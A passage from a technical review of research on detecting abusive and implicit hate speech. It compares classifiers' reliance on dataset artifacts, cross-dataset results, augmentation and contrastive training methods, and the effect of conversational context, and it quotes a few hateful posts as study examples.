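To test whether a classifier relies on the words associated with abuse in its training data, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on the Waseem dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 350 of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and judged at most 5 percent of the 500 to be abusive, so at least 325 of the flagged tweets were harmless.

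They also removed words from the dataset and trained and tested the program again.

| Words available to the classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All words | 80.9 | 80.1 | 80.5 |
| Without the 17 search terms | 76.7 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Without 25 topic words | 75.1 | 74.4 | 74.7 |

The 25 topic words were among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse, although the researchers saw no connection between their meaning and abusive language. They make up about 0.2 percent of the vocabulary, but removing them lowered F1 by almost six points. Even the search terms predicted the label. For example, one anti-feminist hashtag was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones.

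Wiegand and colleagues note that their list of topic words is incomplete, so the true effect is probably larger. But they report no comparison with removing 25 strongly associated insults, which would presumably also lower F1. The experiment shows that FastText used the topic words, but not that it gave them more weight than better evidence.

The labels may depend on the topic. Waseem and Hovy labelled one tweet sexist although it did little more than call some lemon tarts horrible and include a cooking show's hashtag. A second annotator disagreed. Waseem and Hovy say they preferred the sexist label in many such cases where the context was missing. A classifier that learned to flag the hashtag would give this tweet the same label they did.

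The choice of users also left Waseem with two accounts that wrote more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets and one that wrote 99 percent of the racist ones. A classifier can do well at detecting racism in this dataset by recognising one person's style and subjects, even without the account name. Two research teams gave their classifiers information about each tweet's author and reported good results, but they had tested only on this dataset.

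### Moving to another dataset

A cross-dataset test removes most of these advantages, because the word "football" is unlikely to predict abuse in two unrelated collections. Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText on each dataset and tested it on the other five. The bold figures repeat the F1 scores within each dataset.

| Trained on | Kaggle | Founta | Razavi | Warner | Waseem | Kumar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
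| Kaggle | **88.2** | 85.8 | 76.2 | 63.9 | 60.3 | 62.5 |
| Founta | 84.7 | **87.3** | 70.1 | 66.1 | 64.8 | 61.3 |
| Razavi | 72.2 | 73.3 | **83.3** | 60.2 | 61.8 | 60.6 |
| Warner | 54.8 | 55.7 | 49.3 | **71.8** | 61.8 | 52.9 |
| Waseem | 61.2 | 60.9 | 53.0 | 61.7 | **80.5** | 55.2 |
| Kumar | 69.3 | 65.9 | 63.0 | 55.7 | 59.2 | **70.4** |

The classifier trained on Waseem dropped from 80.5 to between 53.0 and 61.7 when tested on other datasets. The one trained on Warner scored 54.8 on Kaggle, where a program that never flagged anything would get about 47. By contrast, the classifiers trained on Kaggle and Founta lost only two or three points when tested on each other's data. Insults and swearwords are much the same on Wikipedia and Twitter.

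Training FastText on the implicit abuse in one dataset did little to help it classify another. Warner, Waseem and Kumar all contain a lot of implicit abuse, but the best outside training data for each was either Kaggle or Founta, the two datasets with the most explicit abuse. Even then, no classifier trained on another dataset scored above 66.1 on any of the three.

The Kumar dataset fits this account less well. A classifier trained on it scored an F1 of 69.3 on Kaggle, only a point below its score on Kumar's own messages. A cross-dataset test also changes the definition of abuse along with the topic, because the datasets' developers defined abuse differently. Reducing the labels to two doesn't remove that difference.

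A classifier's reliance on topic words, like its reliance on group names, can hide the explicit–implicit gap as well as cause it. Suppose 80 of the 100 implicitly sexist tweets in a test mention football. A classifier that flags every mention of football has a recall of 0.80 on implicit abuse without recognizing the sexism. If it also catches 80 percent of the explicit abuse by its swearwords, the gap is zero. The gap would appear only when someone tested the classifier on implicit sexism about another topic, such as housework. Wiegand and colleagues didn't score explicit and implicit messages separately, so their results don't show how much of the gap the topic words hid.

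### Is the selection method really to blame?

The six datasets come from different platforms, so Wikipedia's comments may simply be easier to classify than Facebook's. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) therefore applies both selection methods to each of two large collections. Razo and Kübler drew sets of 20,000 comments from each collection, either at random or by searching for topic words such as "immigration" and "feminism", and trained and tested a support vector machine on each set.

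| Collection | F1 on abusive comments, random selection | F1 on abusive comments, topic selection |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Comments selected by topic were harder to classify in both collections. On Wikipedia, part of the reason may be that the topic sets contained a smaller share of abusive comments (6.2 against 9.5 percent), since a rarer class tends to get a lower F1. In Civil Comments, abuse was slightly more common in the topic sets, so rarity can't explain the lower scores there. But scores differed far more between the two collections than between the selection methods, and Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the text can matter more than how it was selected.

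They also had doubts about the lexicon used to calculate the explicit shares. Its basic version listed 551 words as abusive, including "aloof" and "gossip". When three native speakers reviewed the list, at least two of them agreed that a word was abusive for only 151 of the words. Wiegand and colleagues had checked a sample of messages and were fairly confident that the ranking of the datasets was right, but the exact percentages are less certain.

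### What classifiers learn from harmless messages

The harmless examples in a dataset can mislead a classifier too. In *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020) sorted about 160,000 Wikipedia comments into 20 topics with a program that groups texts by shared vocabulary. Eleven topics, covering 54 percent of the comments, were about running Wikipedia, such as editing, citing sources and deleting articles, and comments on them were rarely toxic. When the researchers trained BERT only on these comments, it wrongly flagged many ordinary tweets, apparently because it had learned to associate harmless messages with Wikipedia.

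Trained on the full dataset, BERT recognised 96 percent of harmless tweets from Founta. How much abuse it caught depended on the kind:

| Tweets | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Abusive (Founta) | 94% |
| Hateful (Founta) | 62% |
| Racist (Waseem) | 35% |
| Sexist (Waseem) | 26% |

BERT caught nearly all tweets whose vocabulary matched the one openly offensive topic, whichever group they came from. Its ability to detect explicit abuse therefore carried over almost perfectly from Wikipedia to Twitter. The low figures for the Waseem dataset are harder to interpret, because a complaint about lemon tarts, for example, is labelled sexist there, which BERT could hardly have predicted.

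The ratio of harmless to toxic comments in the training data also mattered. As Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko added harmless comments, BERT detected fewer abusive tweets of every kind. The loss was small for Founta's abusive tweets but considerable for the hateful, racist and sexist ones. A likely reason is that BERT classified most swearing as toxic with high confidence but much of the rest with low confidence, so a slight shift towards "harmless" changed its decision mainly on tweets without swearwords. Tripling the amount of training data at a fixed ratio made no difference.

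In *HateDay*, Tonneau and colleagues tested classifiers on random tweets as well as existing research datasets. They measured average precision, which is a classifier's precision averaged over all levels of recall. The mean across models and languages was 40 percent on the research datasets and 9.4 percent on the random tweets. This comparison exaggerates the drop because hate speech is much rarer in random tweets, where ranking tweets by chance would score only about 0.7 percent.

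*HateDay* found that, across the eight languages and four countries, detection worked better where research datasets concentrated on the same targets as the hate in the random tweets (r = 0.76). The number of labelled messages had no clear relation to performance. These results are suggestive at best, with only twelve data points, but they agree with the finding that more data of the same kind didn't help BERT. *HateDay* doesn't distinguish explicit from implicit hate speech, so it can't show which a mismatch in targets affects more.

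### Jokes and group names

Later datasets with more implicit abuse also have artifacts. In their 2021 position paper on implicit abuse, Wiegand and colleagues examined SBIC, which combines tweets, Stormfront posts, Reddit jokes and material from other sources. Most of the jokes consist of a question followed by a short answer, and more than 80 percent of the messages with this form are abusive. A classifier can therefore label most of them correctly by recognising the form without understanding the joke. This particularly affects implicit abuse, since jokes made up about 41 percent of the implicitly abusive messages the researchers sampled from SBIC.

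Names of groups are almost as informative:

| Identity term | Messages with the term that are abusive |
|---|---|
| Woman | 67.3% |
| Lesbian | 71.7% |
| Gay | 75.2% |
| Black | 87.2% |
| Muslim | 87.8% |
| Jew | 93.8% |

A classifier that flagged every message containing the word "Jew" would be right more than nine times out of ten in this dataset, but it would be useless on most platforms. Deleting the names of groups doesn't solve the problem, because other words, such as "ISIS", often reveal which group a message is about.

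The merged sources also differ in style and in how much of their content is abusive. Posts from Stormfront are longer and more grammatical than the tweets from Founta, and most of them are probably abusive, compared with only about 14 percent of the tweets. A classifier could therefore make a good first guess at the label by learning to tell forum posts from tweets.

Wiegand and colleagues argue that developers should pay more attention to harmless messages. An artifact doesn't help a classifier if it is as common in harmless messages as in abusive ones. The researchers found suitable harmless messages among 50 random tweets containing the claim that homosexuality is unnatural. In 76 percent of the tweets, the writer was reporting the claim to oppose it.

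### A dataset built to avoid shortcuts

The dataset that Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer published in 2022 follows this advice. Every sentence, abusive or not, has a group as its subject and a verb with a negative meaning, so a classifier cannot infer the label from the group's name or the negative tone. "Muslims groan under the recession", for example, is harmless. But because all the sentences have a similar structure, a classifier trained on them may not recognise the same hostility in a differently built sentence.

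Parent, Georgiades and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Identity Hate Classification and Data Bias*, tested this with three older kinds of classifier. They trained the classifiers on the 2022 dataset and tested them on AbuseEval's implicitly abusive tweets, which they had relabelled by whether the abuse targets an identity group. About half of the tweets target one. In a further test, they replaced the rest with harmless tweets. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

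| Test | Support vector machine | Random forest | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 dataset | 74.3 | 70.6 | 73.6 |
| AbuseEval, identity abuse against other tweets | 53.2 | 51.3 | 58.6 |
| AbuseEval, identity abuse against harmless tweets | 51.8 | 44.1 | 59.9 |

Guessing would score about 50 on a test with two equally common classes, so two of the three classifiers had learned almost nothing that worked on AbuseEval. Different target groups only partly explain the low scores. On abuse of the groups that the 2022 dataset covers, the scores were 58.3, 52.4 and 65.3, still well below those on the original dataset.

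When Parent and colleagues added a fifth of the AbuseEval tweets to the training data, the scores on the remaining tweets rose to between 64.5 and 71.4. They take this as confirmation that the uniform sentence structure had caused the drop.

The experiment shows that the classifiers failed to generalise, but it is weak evidence that syntax was the reason. The AbuseEval tweets also differ from the 2022 dataset in vocabulary, subject matter and annotators, and adding some of them to the training data would help with any of these differences. Classifiers of these three kinds also usually work from word counts, and if these did, they could hardly detect sentence structure at all. A better test would express the same accusations in several sentence patterns and keep everything else the same.

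### Is explicit abuse more common, or only easier to notice?

About three quarters of the abuse in the Kaggle and Founta datasets is explicit, and both datasets began with random samples. In 2019 and again in 2021, Wiegand and colleagues left open whether most online abuse is explicit, because annotators may notice explicit abuse more readily than implicit abuse. Founta's figure also results partly from how the dataset was built, since each of the 10,000 tweets added to its random sample had to contain an offensive word.

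*Deciphering Implicit Hate* (2021) found the opposite proportions in 5,000 tweets with images. Of the hateful tweets, 36.9 percent were explicit and 63.1 percent were implicit. But 37 percent of all the tweets were hateful, about fifty times the average in *HateDay*, so the sample can't be close to random either.

There is some evidence that annotators overlook implicit abuse. The annotators of *ConvAbuse* (2021), a dataset of conversations with chatbots, found implicit abuse particularly hard to tell from harmless remarks. They had to infer the tone from capital letters and punctuation, or from the conversation, as with the question "Does it please you to believe I am stupid?"

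Suppose explicit and implicit abuse were equally common, but annotators noticed 95 percent of the explicit messages and only 30 percent of the implicit ones. The abuse labeled in the dataset would then be 76 percent explicit, about the same as in Kaggle and Founta. These rates are invented, because no one has measured how much implicit abuse annotators miss, but they are consistent with the published proportions. Even a random sample would not show how common implicit abuse is unless its annotators knew the context and the coded references. There would also have to be enough money to have them read hundreds of thousands of mostly harmless messages.

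In this example, 70 percent of the implicit abuse would be labeled "harmless" in the training data, so a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would learn not to flag such messages.

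## Does adding implicit examples or changing the training close the gap?

No method has closed the gap so far. The best-documented attempt, on ISHate, cut the difference in F1 between explicit and implicit hate speech from 0.42 to 0.30, but much of that improvement may come from identifying the kind of hate speech more accurately rather than from detecting more of it. The attempts still help test possible causes. If classifiers miss implicit hate speech only because they are trained on too few examples of it, adding examples should remove the gap. If the vectors of implicit messages lie too close to those of harmless ones, a training method that moves them apart should help.

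A higher score on implicit hate speech doesn't show that the gap has narrowed, because the explicit score may have risen just as much. A classifier can also narrow the gap in recall by flagging more of everything, so the number of false positives matters too. Few studies report both performance on explicit hate speech and false positives.

### More versions of the same messages

Only 866 of ISHate's training messages, or 4.2 percent, are implicit. Ocampo and colleagues created variants of them by replacing names or adjectives, inserting adverbs, shuffling or deleting words at random, and translating messages into Russian and back. They also used the language model GPT-2 to generate new ones. In one variant, "Moslem Arabs" replaced "Muslims" in the question "Have Muslims ever made a contribution to our society?" Together, these methods added 23,957 messages, which raised the share of implicit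 hate speech in the training data to 56 percent. They did not change the test set.

Adding all the extra messages raised HateBERT's F1 on implicit hate speech from 0.412 to 0.529. The other three classifiers did best with back-translation alone, which added only 748 messages. The last two columns below are calculated from the published precision and recall, for a test set of 2,681 harmless and 1,687 hateful messages.

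| Classifier and extra data | Implicit recall | Explicit F1 | Harmless messages flagged | Hateful messages labelled harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateBERT, all methods | 0.382 → 0.559 | 0.829 → 0.827 | 295 → 279 | 253 → 258 |
| BERT, back-translation | 0.371 → 0.608 | 0.821 → 0.825 | 287 → 303 | 257 → 238 |
| DeBERTa, back-translation | 0.419 → 0.543 | 0.851 → 0.844 | 271 → 308 | 190 → 209 |
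| Sentence encoder + support vector machine, back-translation | 0.382 → 0.645 | 0.784 → 0.785 | 359 → 386 | 293 → 264 |

HateBERT labeled 33 more implicit messages correctly but missed about as many hateful messages as before. The simplest explanation is that it learned to label implicit hate speech "implicit" instead of "explicit", but these figures don't rule out that it also caught more implicit messages and missed more explicit ones. BERT and the support vector machine missed 19 and 29 fewer hateful messages, respectively, but also flagged 16 and 27 more harmless ones. Lowering the decision threshold might have had the same effect.

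The kind of variant mattered more than the number. Adding 828 messages made by replacing names raised BERT's F1 on implicit hate speech only from 0.382 to 0.395, whereas adding 748 back-translated messages raised it to 0.523. Back-translation rewords the whole sentence, which may be why it helped more.

Implicit hate speech's small share of the training data can't be the whole cause of the gap, because the gap was still 0.30 after implicit hate speech had become the largest class. But this is a weak test of whether classifiers lack varied examples, because 24,000 variants of 866 messages express much the same ideas as the originals. A reworded question about Muslims, for example, contains no new stereotype.

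A class's share of the training data seems to have some effect on how well it is detected. In *Focal Inferential Infusion Coupled with Tractable Density Discrimination for Implicit Hate Detection*, Masud, Bajpai and Chakraborty (2023) trained BERT with three labels on several datasets. On AbuseEval, which has 2,129 explicit and 798 implicit tweets, F1 was 0.50 on the explicit class and 0.23 on the implicit one. On Latent Hatred, which has 1,089 explicit and 7,100 implicit tweets, the scores were 0.27 and 0.56. The rarer class scored lower both times. But ElSherief and colleagues had removed tweets with listed swearwords and hateful terms from Latent Hatred, so its explicit tweets are also unusually hard to recognise.

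Adding more examples may stop helping at some point. In *KTCR*, Garg, Kavuri and colleagues (2024) report that performance eventually falls as implicit examples are added, and they propose preventing this by having a larger model guide the training of a smaller one. They used this method on a classifier trained on Wikipedia comments, adding pandemic-era posts about East Asian people to its training data. Macro-F1 was 0.72 whether they added 3,000, 5,000 or 8,000 posts. The area under the curve rose from 0.76 to 0.81, so the classifier got better at ranking posts even though its decisions didn't improve. The paper reports neither false positive rates nor separate scores for explicit hate speech.

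### New messages

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) is a better test of variety. Its 274,186 machine-written statements cover 13 minority groups, and 98.2 percent contain no profanity or slurs. Unlike in older datasets, a group's name alone doesn't predict the label, because about half the statements on each group are meant to be toxic and half harmless.

Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned two existing classifiers, HateBERT and a version of RoBERTa, on ToxiGen. They then tested both on ToxiGen and on three datasets written by people. The table gives the area under the curve, where 0.5 is chance.

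| Test data | HateBERT before | HateBERT after | RoBERTa before | RoBERTa after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBIC | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| Latent Hatred | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| DynaHate | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| ToxiGen | 0.57 | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.93 |

Both classifiers improved on all three human-written datasets, so new implicit examples help. But they improved far more on ToxiGen itself, probably because much of what they learned was specific to its machine-written sentences. The area under the curve doesn't depend on a threshold, so flagging more messages can't by itself explain the gains. However, Hartvigsen and colleagues don't give a false positive rate at any threshold. They also don't score explicit and implicit messages separately, so the gap may have narrowed, widened or stayed the same.

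The training labels were also unreliable. They recorded whether a statement was meant to be toxic, and when people checked a small sample, they judged only 67.7 percent of the statements labelled toxic to be toxic. ISHate's annotators labelled 183 of its 353 hateful messages from ToxiGen as explicit, even though nearly all of ToxiGen contains no slurs.

In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) built the DynaHate dataset by having trained annotators write messages to fool a classifier. They started with a RoBERTa classifier trained on 468,928 messages from 11 earlier datasets. They retrained it on the annotators' messages, and the annotators then tried to fool the new version. After four rounds, the dataset had 41,255 messages, 54 percent of them hateful. From the second round on, half were minimal edits that reversed the label of another message, for example by turning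 an attack on Muslims into "Muslims are not a threat to the UK". Such pairs make it hard for a classifier to rely on the group's name.

From the second round onwards, the annotators also recorded the type of hate. "Animosity" covers implicit or subtle abuse, and "derogation" covers open attacks and insults. The table shows how often the classifier mislabelled messages of each type.

| Type of message | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
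|---|---|---|---|
| Animosity | 40.1% | 53.8% | 44.5% |
| Derogation | 28.7% | 29.2% | 26.9% |
| Threats | 18.4% | 17.7% | 18.3% |
| Support for hateful groups or acts | 53.8% | 59.6% | 49.2% |
| Harmless messages | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

The difference between animosity and derogation was 11 points in the second round and 18 in the fourth, with no sign of narrowing. The training may still have helped, because the annotators got better at fooling the classifier and wrote harder messages each round. Some explicit hate was also hard to detect. Messages that openly supported hateful groups or acts fooled the classifier even more often than animosity did, although there were only 207 of them.

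The improvement is clearer on HateCheck, whose sentences stay the same. Accuracy rose from 60 percent for the first classifier to 95 percent for the last, which correctly labelled 95 percent of the hateful sentences and 93 percent of the harmless ones. The second version got only 67 percent of the harmless sentences right. Vidgen and colleagues caution that some of the tricks they suggested to the annotators resemble HateCheck's tests. They don't give HateCheck results for implicit derogation alone.

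### Moving a post towards its implied meaning

Ordinary fine-tuning trains a classifier only to give each message the right label. Contrastive learning also adjusts the distances between the messages' vectors. It pairs each message with another and trains the network to give the two similar vectors, while moving the vectors of other messages farther away.

*Generalizable Implicit Hate Speech Detection using Contrastive Learning* (Kim, Park and Han, 2022) pairs each hateful post with an annotator's statement of what the post implies. Many differently worded posts imply the same thing, so moving each of them towards that statement should also bring them closer together. Each harmless post is paired with a copy in which some words are replaced by synonyms.

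The network first turns each text into a vector of length 1. The similarity of two texts is then the dot product of their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a text *i* with partner *i*⁺, the contrastive loss is

loss(*i*) = −log [ exp(*h*(*i*) · *h*(*i*⁺) / τ) / Σ exp(*h*(*i*) · *h*(*k*) / τ) ]

where *h* gives a text's vector, and the sum runs over every other text *k* in the batch, including the partner. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when the partner is much more similar to the text than anything else in the batch.

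Suppose a batch contains only three texts:

1. The hateful post "my world orbits around whites as it should"
2. Its written implication, that people of color are inferior to white people
3. A harmless post that condemns white supremacy

Before training, the first text might have a similarity of 0.2 to its implication and 0.6 to the harmless post on the same subject. With τ = 0.5, the fraction in the formula is exp(0.4) / [exp(0.4) + exp(1.2)], or 0.31, and the loss is 1.17. Training adjusts the network to lower the loss. If the similarities change to 0.8 and 0.1, the fraction becomes 0.80 and the loss falls to 0.22. The hateful post is now close to its implication and far from the harmless post, even though the two posts share a subject.

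Real batches contain more posts, and each text serves as *i* in turn. Kim and colleagues add this loss to the usual classification loss, with a weight that balances the two. The classifier needs the written implications only during training and afterwards receives just the post.

They trained BERT and HateBERT on Latent Hatred and tested them on three datasets. The table gives F1, averaged over five training runs.

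| Model and training | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 0.777 | 0.568 | 0.531 |
| BERT, synonym copies as partners | 0.774 | 0.581 | 0.546 |
| BERT, implications as partners | 0.780 | 0.607 | 0.579 |
| HateBERT, ordinary | 0.764 | 0.587 | 0.547 |
| HateBERT, synonym copies as partners | 0.765 | 0.584 | 0.545 |
| HateBERT, implications as partners | 0.774 | 0.635 | 0.594 |

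The implications barely changed the score on Latent Hatred but added four or five points on the other two datasets. Synonym copies helped much less, so the benefit seems to come from the stated meaning and not just from contrastive training. With SBIC as the training data, the gains on other datasets were smaller, about one to two points. Even the best cross-dataset score in the table is 14 points below the same model's score on Latent Hatred.

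Muhamad and Sari (2026), in *Aligning Implied Statements for Implicit Hate Speech Generalizability*, criticise the formula for moving a post away from everything except its partner, including other hateful posts that imply the same thing. Their method instead moves the post away from one example with the opposite label, chosen to be only slightly less similar to the post than its implication is. After training on Latent Hatred, this method scored 0.6 to 1.3 points higher on SBIC and DynaHate than Kim and colleagues' method in the same set-up. HateBERT's score on Latent Hatred itself fell by one point.

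Neither paper reports separate results for explicit and implicit hate speech or gives a false positive rate. The cross-dataset gains are evidence that better vectors help classifiers recognise hate speech in general, but they don't show that the gap between explicit and implicit detection narrowed.

### Bringing explicit and implicit messages together

If classifiers recognise explicit hate speech well, giving implicit messages vectors similar to those of explicit ones might help classifiers detect them. In *Unmasking the Hidden Meaning*, Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata (2023) paired each implicit message with a random explicit message about the same group. They also paired hateful messages with harmless ones. A pair of hateful messages with similarity *s* adds max(0, *m* − *s*)² to the loss, so training moves them together until their similarity reaches a chosen value *m*. A pair with one hateful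 and one harmless message adds *s*², so training moves them apart.

In two-dimensional plots, the explicit and implicit messages began to overlap. Ocampo, Cabrio and Villata trained HateBERT on each of five datasets and tested it on all five. Compared with ordinary training, F1 rose in only 8 of the 25 combinations and fell in 17, though many differences were small.

The classifiers' false positives on ten kinds of harmless HateCheck sentences fell in 41 of the 50 comparisons and rose in six. The classifier trained on SBIC, for instance, correctly labeled 71 percent of the sentences with reclaimed slurs as harmless, up from 47 percent. But there are no matching results for hateful HateCheck sentences, so the classifiers may have flagged fewer sentences of both kinds.

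The researchers report separate accuracy figures for explicit and implicit hate speech only after the contrastive training. All the test messages come from SBIC, and a hateful message counts as explicit if it contains a word from a list of profanities.

| Trained on | Explicit hate speech caught | Implicit hate speech caught | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Hatred | 88% | 88% | 53% |
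| SBIC | 90% | 84% | 14% |
| DynaHate | 61% | 67% | 17% |
| ISHate | 55% | 47% | 12% |
| ToxiGen | 79% | 86% | 66% |

Training on Latent Hatred removed the gap in recall, and training on ToxiGen reversed it. But these two classifiers flagged more than half of the harmless messages, which is too many for them to be useful as filters. The classifier trained on DynaHate had a lower false positive rate of 17 percent and caught a slightly larger share of implicit than explicit hate speech, but it still missed a third of the implicit messages. Without the same figures for ordinary training, we can't tell whether the pairing caused any of these results.

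Masud and colleagues combined several of these ideas in a method called FiADD. It divides each class into three clusters, moves messages towards the centre of their own cluster, and moves them away from nearby clusters of other classes. It also moves implicit messages towards the centre of their written implications and gives more weight to messages near a boundary between classes. AbuseEval had no written implications, so the researchers wrote them for all 798 implicit tweets.

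With three labels, the full method raised BERT's F1 on Latent Hatred's implicit tweets from 0.558 to 0.576, while F1 on harmless tweets fell from 0.772 to 0.747. On AbuseEval, the gap widened, contrary to the method's aim. F1 rose from 0.503 to 0.523 on explicit tweets and fell from 0.233 to 0.209 on implicit ones. These scores come from the best of three training runs, and Masud and colleagues say that significance tests would be inconclusive. They report F1 for harmless messages but no false positive rate.

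On all three datasets that Masud and colleagues used, the vectors for implicit messages ended up closer to those for their written implications than after ordinary training, as intended. Yet detection improved little or not at all, so moving a message closer to its written implication evidently isn't enough for a classifier to label it correctly.

*HatePrototypes* suggests that trained models represent explicit and implicit hate speech in partly similar ways. A prototype for hateful or harmless messages can be built from as few as 50 examples, and prototypes from an explicit benchmark also worked on an implicit one and vice versa. The models had already been trained to detect hate speech or unsafe content, so the 50 examples only had to locate a distinction the models had already learned. A complete lack of relevant knowledge is therefore an unlikely cause of the gap. These results don't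 measure the gap itself, because the explicit and implicit messages come from different benchmarks.

### Stronger encoders

The experiments so far mostly used BERT or close relatives of it. In *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025), Cheremetiev, Ngo and colleagues instead used newer embedding models, most of them built on large language models. These models turn a text into a vector that can be used for any purpose, such as search. The team added a small classification network and fine-tuned the whole system on labelled messages.

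The table shows macro-F1 after training on Latent Hatred. The first row combines the best earlier results, which come from several methods. On Latent Hatred and ToxiGen, the previous best was the contrastive method from *Label-aware Hard Negative Sampling Strategies with Momentum Contrastive Learning* (2024).

| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | DynaHate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 80.6 | 67.9 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
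| Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 77.0 | 64.0 | 56.7 | 71.4 |
| Jasper (2 billion) | 81.7 | 73.7 | 63.9 | 80.8 |
| NV-Embed (7 billion) | 81.2 | 77.0 | 72.6 | 84.8 |

The best embedding model gained only 1.10 points over the earlier record on Latent Hatred itself, but 20.35 points on ToxiGen. The ToxiGen gain matters more because artifacts of the training data, such as the link between football and sexism, seldom help on another dataset. A moderation system also has to handle topics and writers absent from its training data, so a cross-dataset test is closer to real use.

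However, the 20.35-point gain on ToxiGen, which is machine-written, was the largest. NV-Embed gained between nine and ten points on SBIC and DynaHate. When Cheremetiev and colleagues trained it on SBIC and tested it on Latent Hatred, it scored 66.4, about the same as the best earlier method and 15 points lower than when it was trained on Latent Hatred. By contrast, training it on tweets instead of ToxiGen lowered its ToxiGen score only from 86.7 to 84.8.

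Size alone doesn't explain the improvement, because Qwen3, a text-generating language model slightly larger than NV-Embed, did much worse on all four datasets. The embedding models had contrastive training on large general collections before they were trained on hate speech, which may have helped more than adding a contrastive loss at the end. Background information helped far less. When Cheremetiev and colleagues had Llama 2 write a short explanation of each tweet and gave the explanations to BERTweet, a BERT-type model for tweets, macro-F1 rose by only 0.3 points.

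Within Latent Hatred, the embedding models' advantage was that they produced fewer false positives. NV-Embed flagged 14.3 percent of the harmless tweets, compared with BERTweet's 21.4 percent, but it also caught slightly fewer of the implicit tweets (79.5 percent, compared with 81.8 percent). For the cross-dataset tests, Cheremetiev and colleagues report only accuracy and macro-F1. They also left explicit tweets out of Latent Hatred and didn't separate implicit from explicit hate speech in the other datasets, so their results can't show whether the gap narrowed.

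NV-Embed's remaining errors resemble those of older classifiers. It tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people and to miss hateful ones about the American far right. In one missed tweet, the writer celebrates the collapse of the "alt-lite" and says events are proving the "alt-right" correct about nationalism. Cheremetiev and colleagues attribute such misses to a lack of background knowledge, since a reader has to know what the alt-right is to see the hostility.

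## Does conversational and social context narrow the gap?

A classifier can't detect hostility that isn't in the text it receives, however it is trained. Some messages are hateful only because of what they reply to or who wrote them. Researchers have therefore given classifiers the preceding comments, the news story under discussion, or the author's contacts and earlier posts. This context sometimes improves detection overall, but only one of the main studies scored implicit hate speech separately. In that study, the classifier detected more implicit hate speech when it had information about the author, but not when it had only the conversation.

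### The same words in two conversations

Pérez, Luque and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the impact of contextual information in hate speech detection*, collected replies to tweets by Argentine news outlets. One reply to a story about the first transgender woman to play in Argentina's professional football league was, in translation, "go break some legs boy". Here "boy" denies that she is a woman, but under a story about a young man's first match, the same reply would be rough encouragement. Classifiers that received only the reply missed it, while those that also received the outlet's tweet flagged it.

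Context can also show that a message is harmless. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Keep the hell out", which sounds aggressive, but the previous comment asked for the title of a film with "hell out" in its name.

In the simplest set-up, BERT receives the earlier text, a separator and the text to classify as one sequence. Its vector for a word such as "boy" in the second text can then also depend on the first. But the classifier has to learn from labelled examples to classify only the second text.

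### How often do people need the context?

In 2021, Wiegand and colleagues couldn't assign about a quarter of implicitly abusive posts to a subtype, often because context was missing. Some of these posts were as short as "RIP" or "Ouch!". The share without a subtype ranged from 11 percent in the Warner dataset to 38 percent in Waseem. It is only a rough indication of how many posts depend on context, because a post can fit a subtype and still depend on the conversation.

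A more direct method is to have people label the same messages with and without context. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) did this for 250 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. One group of crowd workers saw only the comment, and another also saw the thread's title and the parent comment (the one being replied to). Xenos and colleagues showed new raters 10,000 news comments from Civil Comments with their parent comments, then compared the new ratings with the original ones. In *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021) had people label 8,018 tweets from the Founta dataset, first with the preceding tweets shown and about three months later without them.

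| Study | Messages | Labels that changed | Effect of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pavlopoulos and colleagues | 250 Wikipedia comments | 5.2% | 9 became toxic, 4 became harmless |
| Xenos and colleagues | 10,000 news comments | 5.3% | Ratings fell more often than they rose |
| Menini and colleagues | 8,018 tweets | At least 8.4% | Abusive share fell from 18% to 10% |

People also disagree when they have the same information, so some of these changes probably have nothing to do with context.

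The 5 percent share is small partly because most of the comments were harmless with or without context. In the Wikipedia sample, raters who saw the parent comment judged 16 comments toxic, and raters who didn't see it judged 9 of those 16 harmless. These counts are very small, and toxicity isn't the same as hate speech, but they suggest that context may matter for a large share of hostile messages even if it rarely matters for messages in general.

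When annotators saw the context, they judged the Wikipedia comments more harshly and the tweets less harshly. This may be because the Founta tweets contain more swearing, and the preceding tweets often show that friends are joking. Menini and colleagues measured how closely the label "abusive" followed the presence of a profanity, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The association was 0.77 when annotators saw only the tweet and 0.39 when they also saw the conversation, so annotators without context had evidently relied on swearwords too.

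### Does the parent comment help a classifier?

To test classifiers, Pavlopoulos and colleagues collected labels for another 20,000 Wikipedia comments, showing raters the context for half of them. They trained several classifiers with and without the parent comment and always tested them on labels from raters who had seen it. BERT's area under the curve was 0.735 either way. Perspective's rose from 0.793 to 0.819 when it received the parent and the comment as one text, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

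They found no evidence that context helps. But only 1.5 percent of the comments labelled with context were toxic, so each test set of 2,000 comments had about 30 toxic ones. If context had helped with a few of them, the experiment could easily have missed it.

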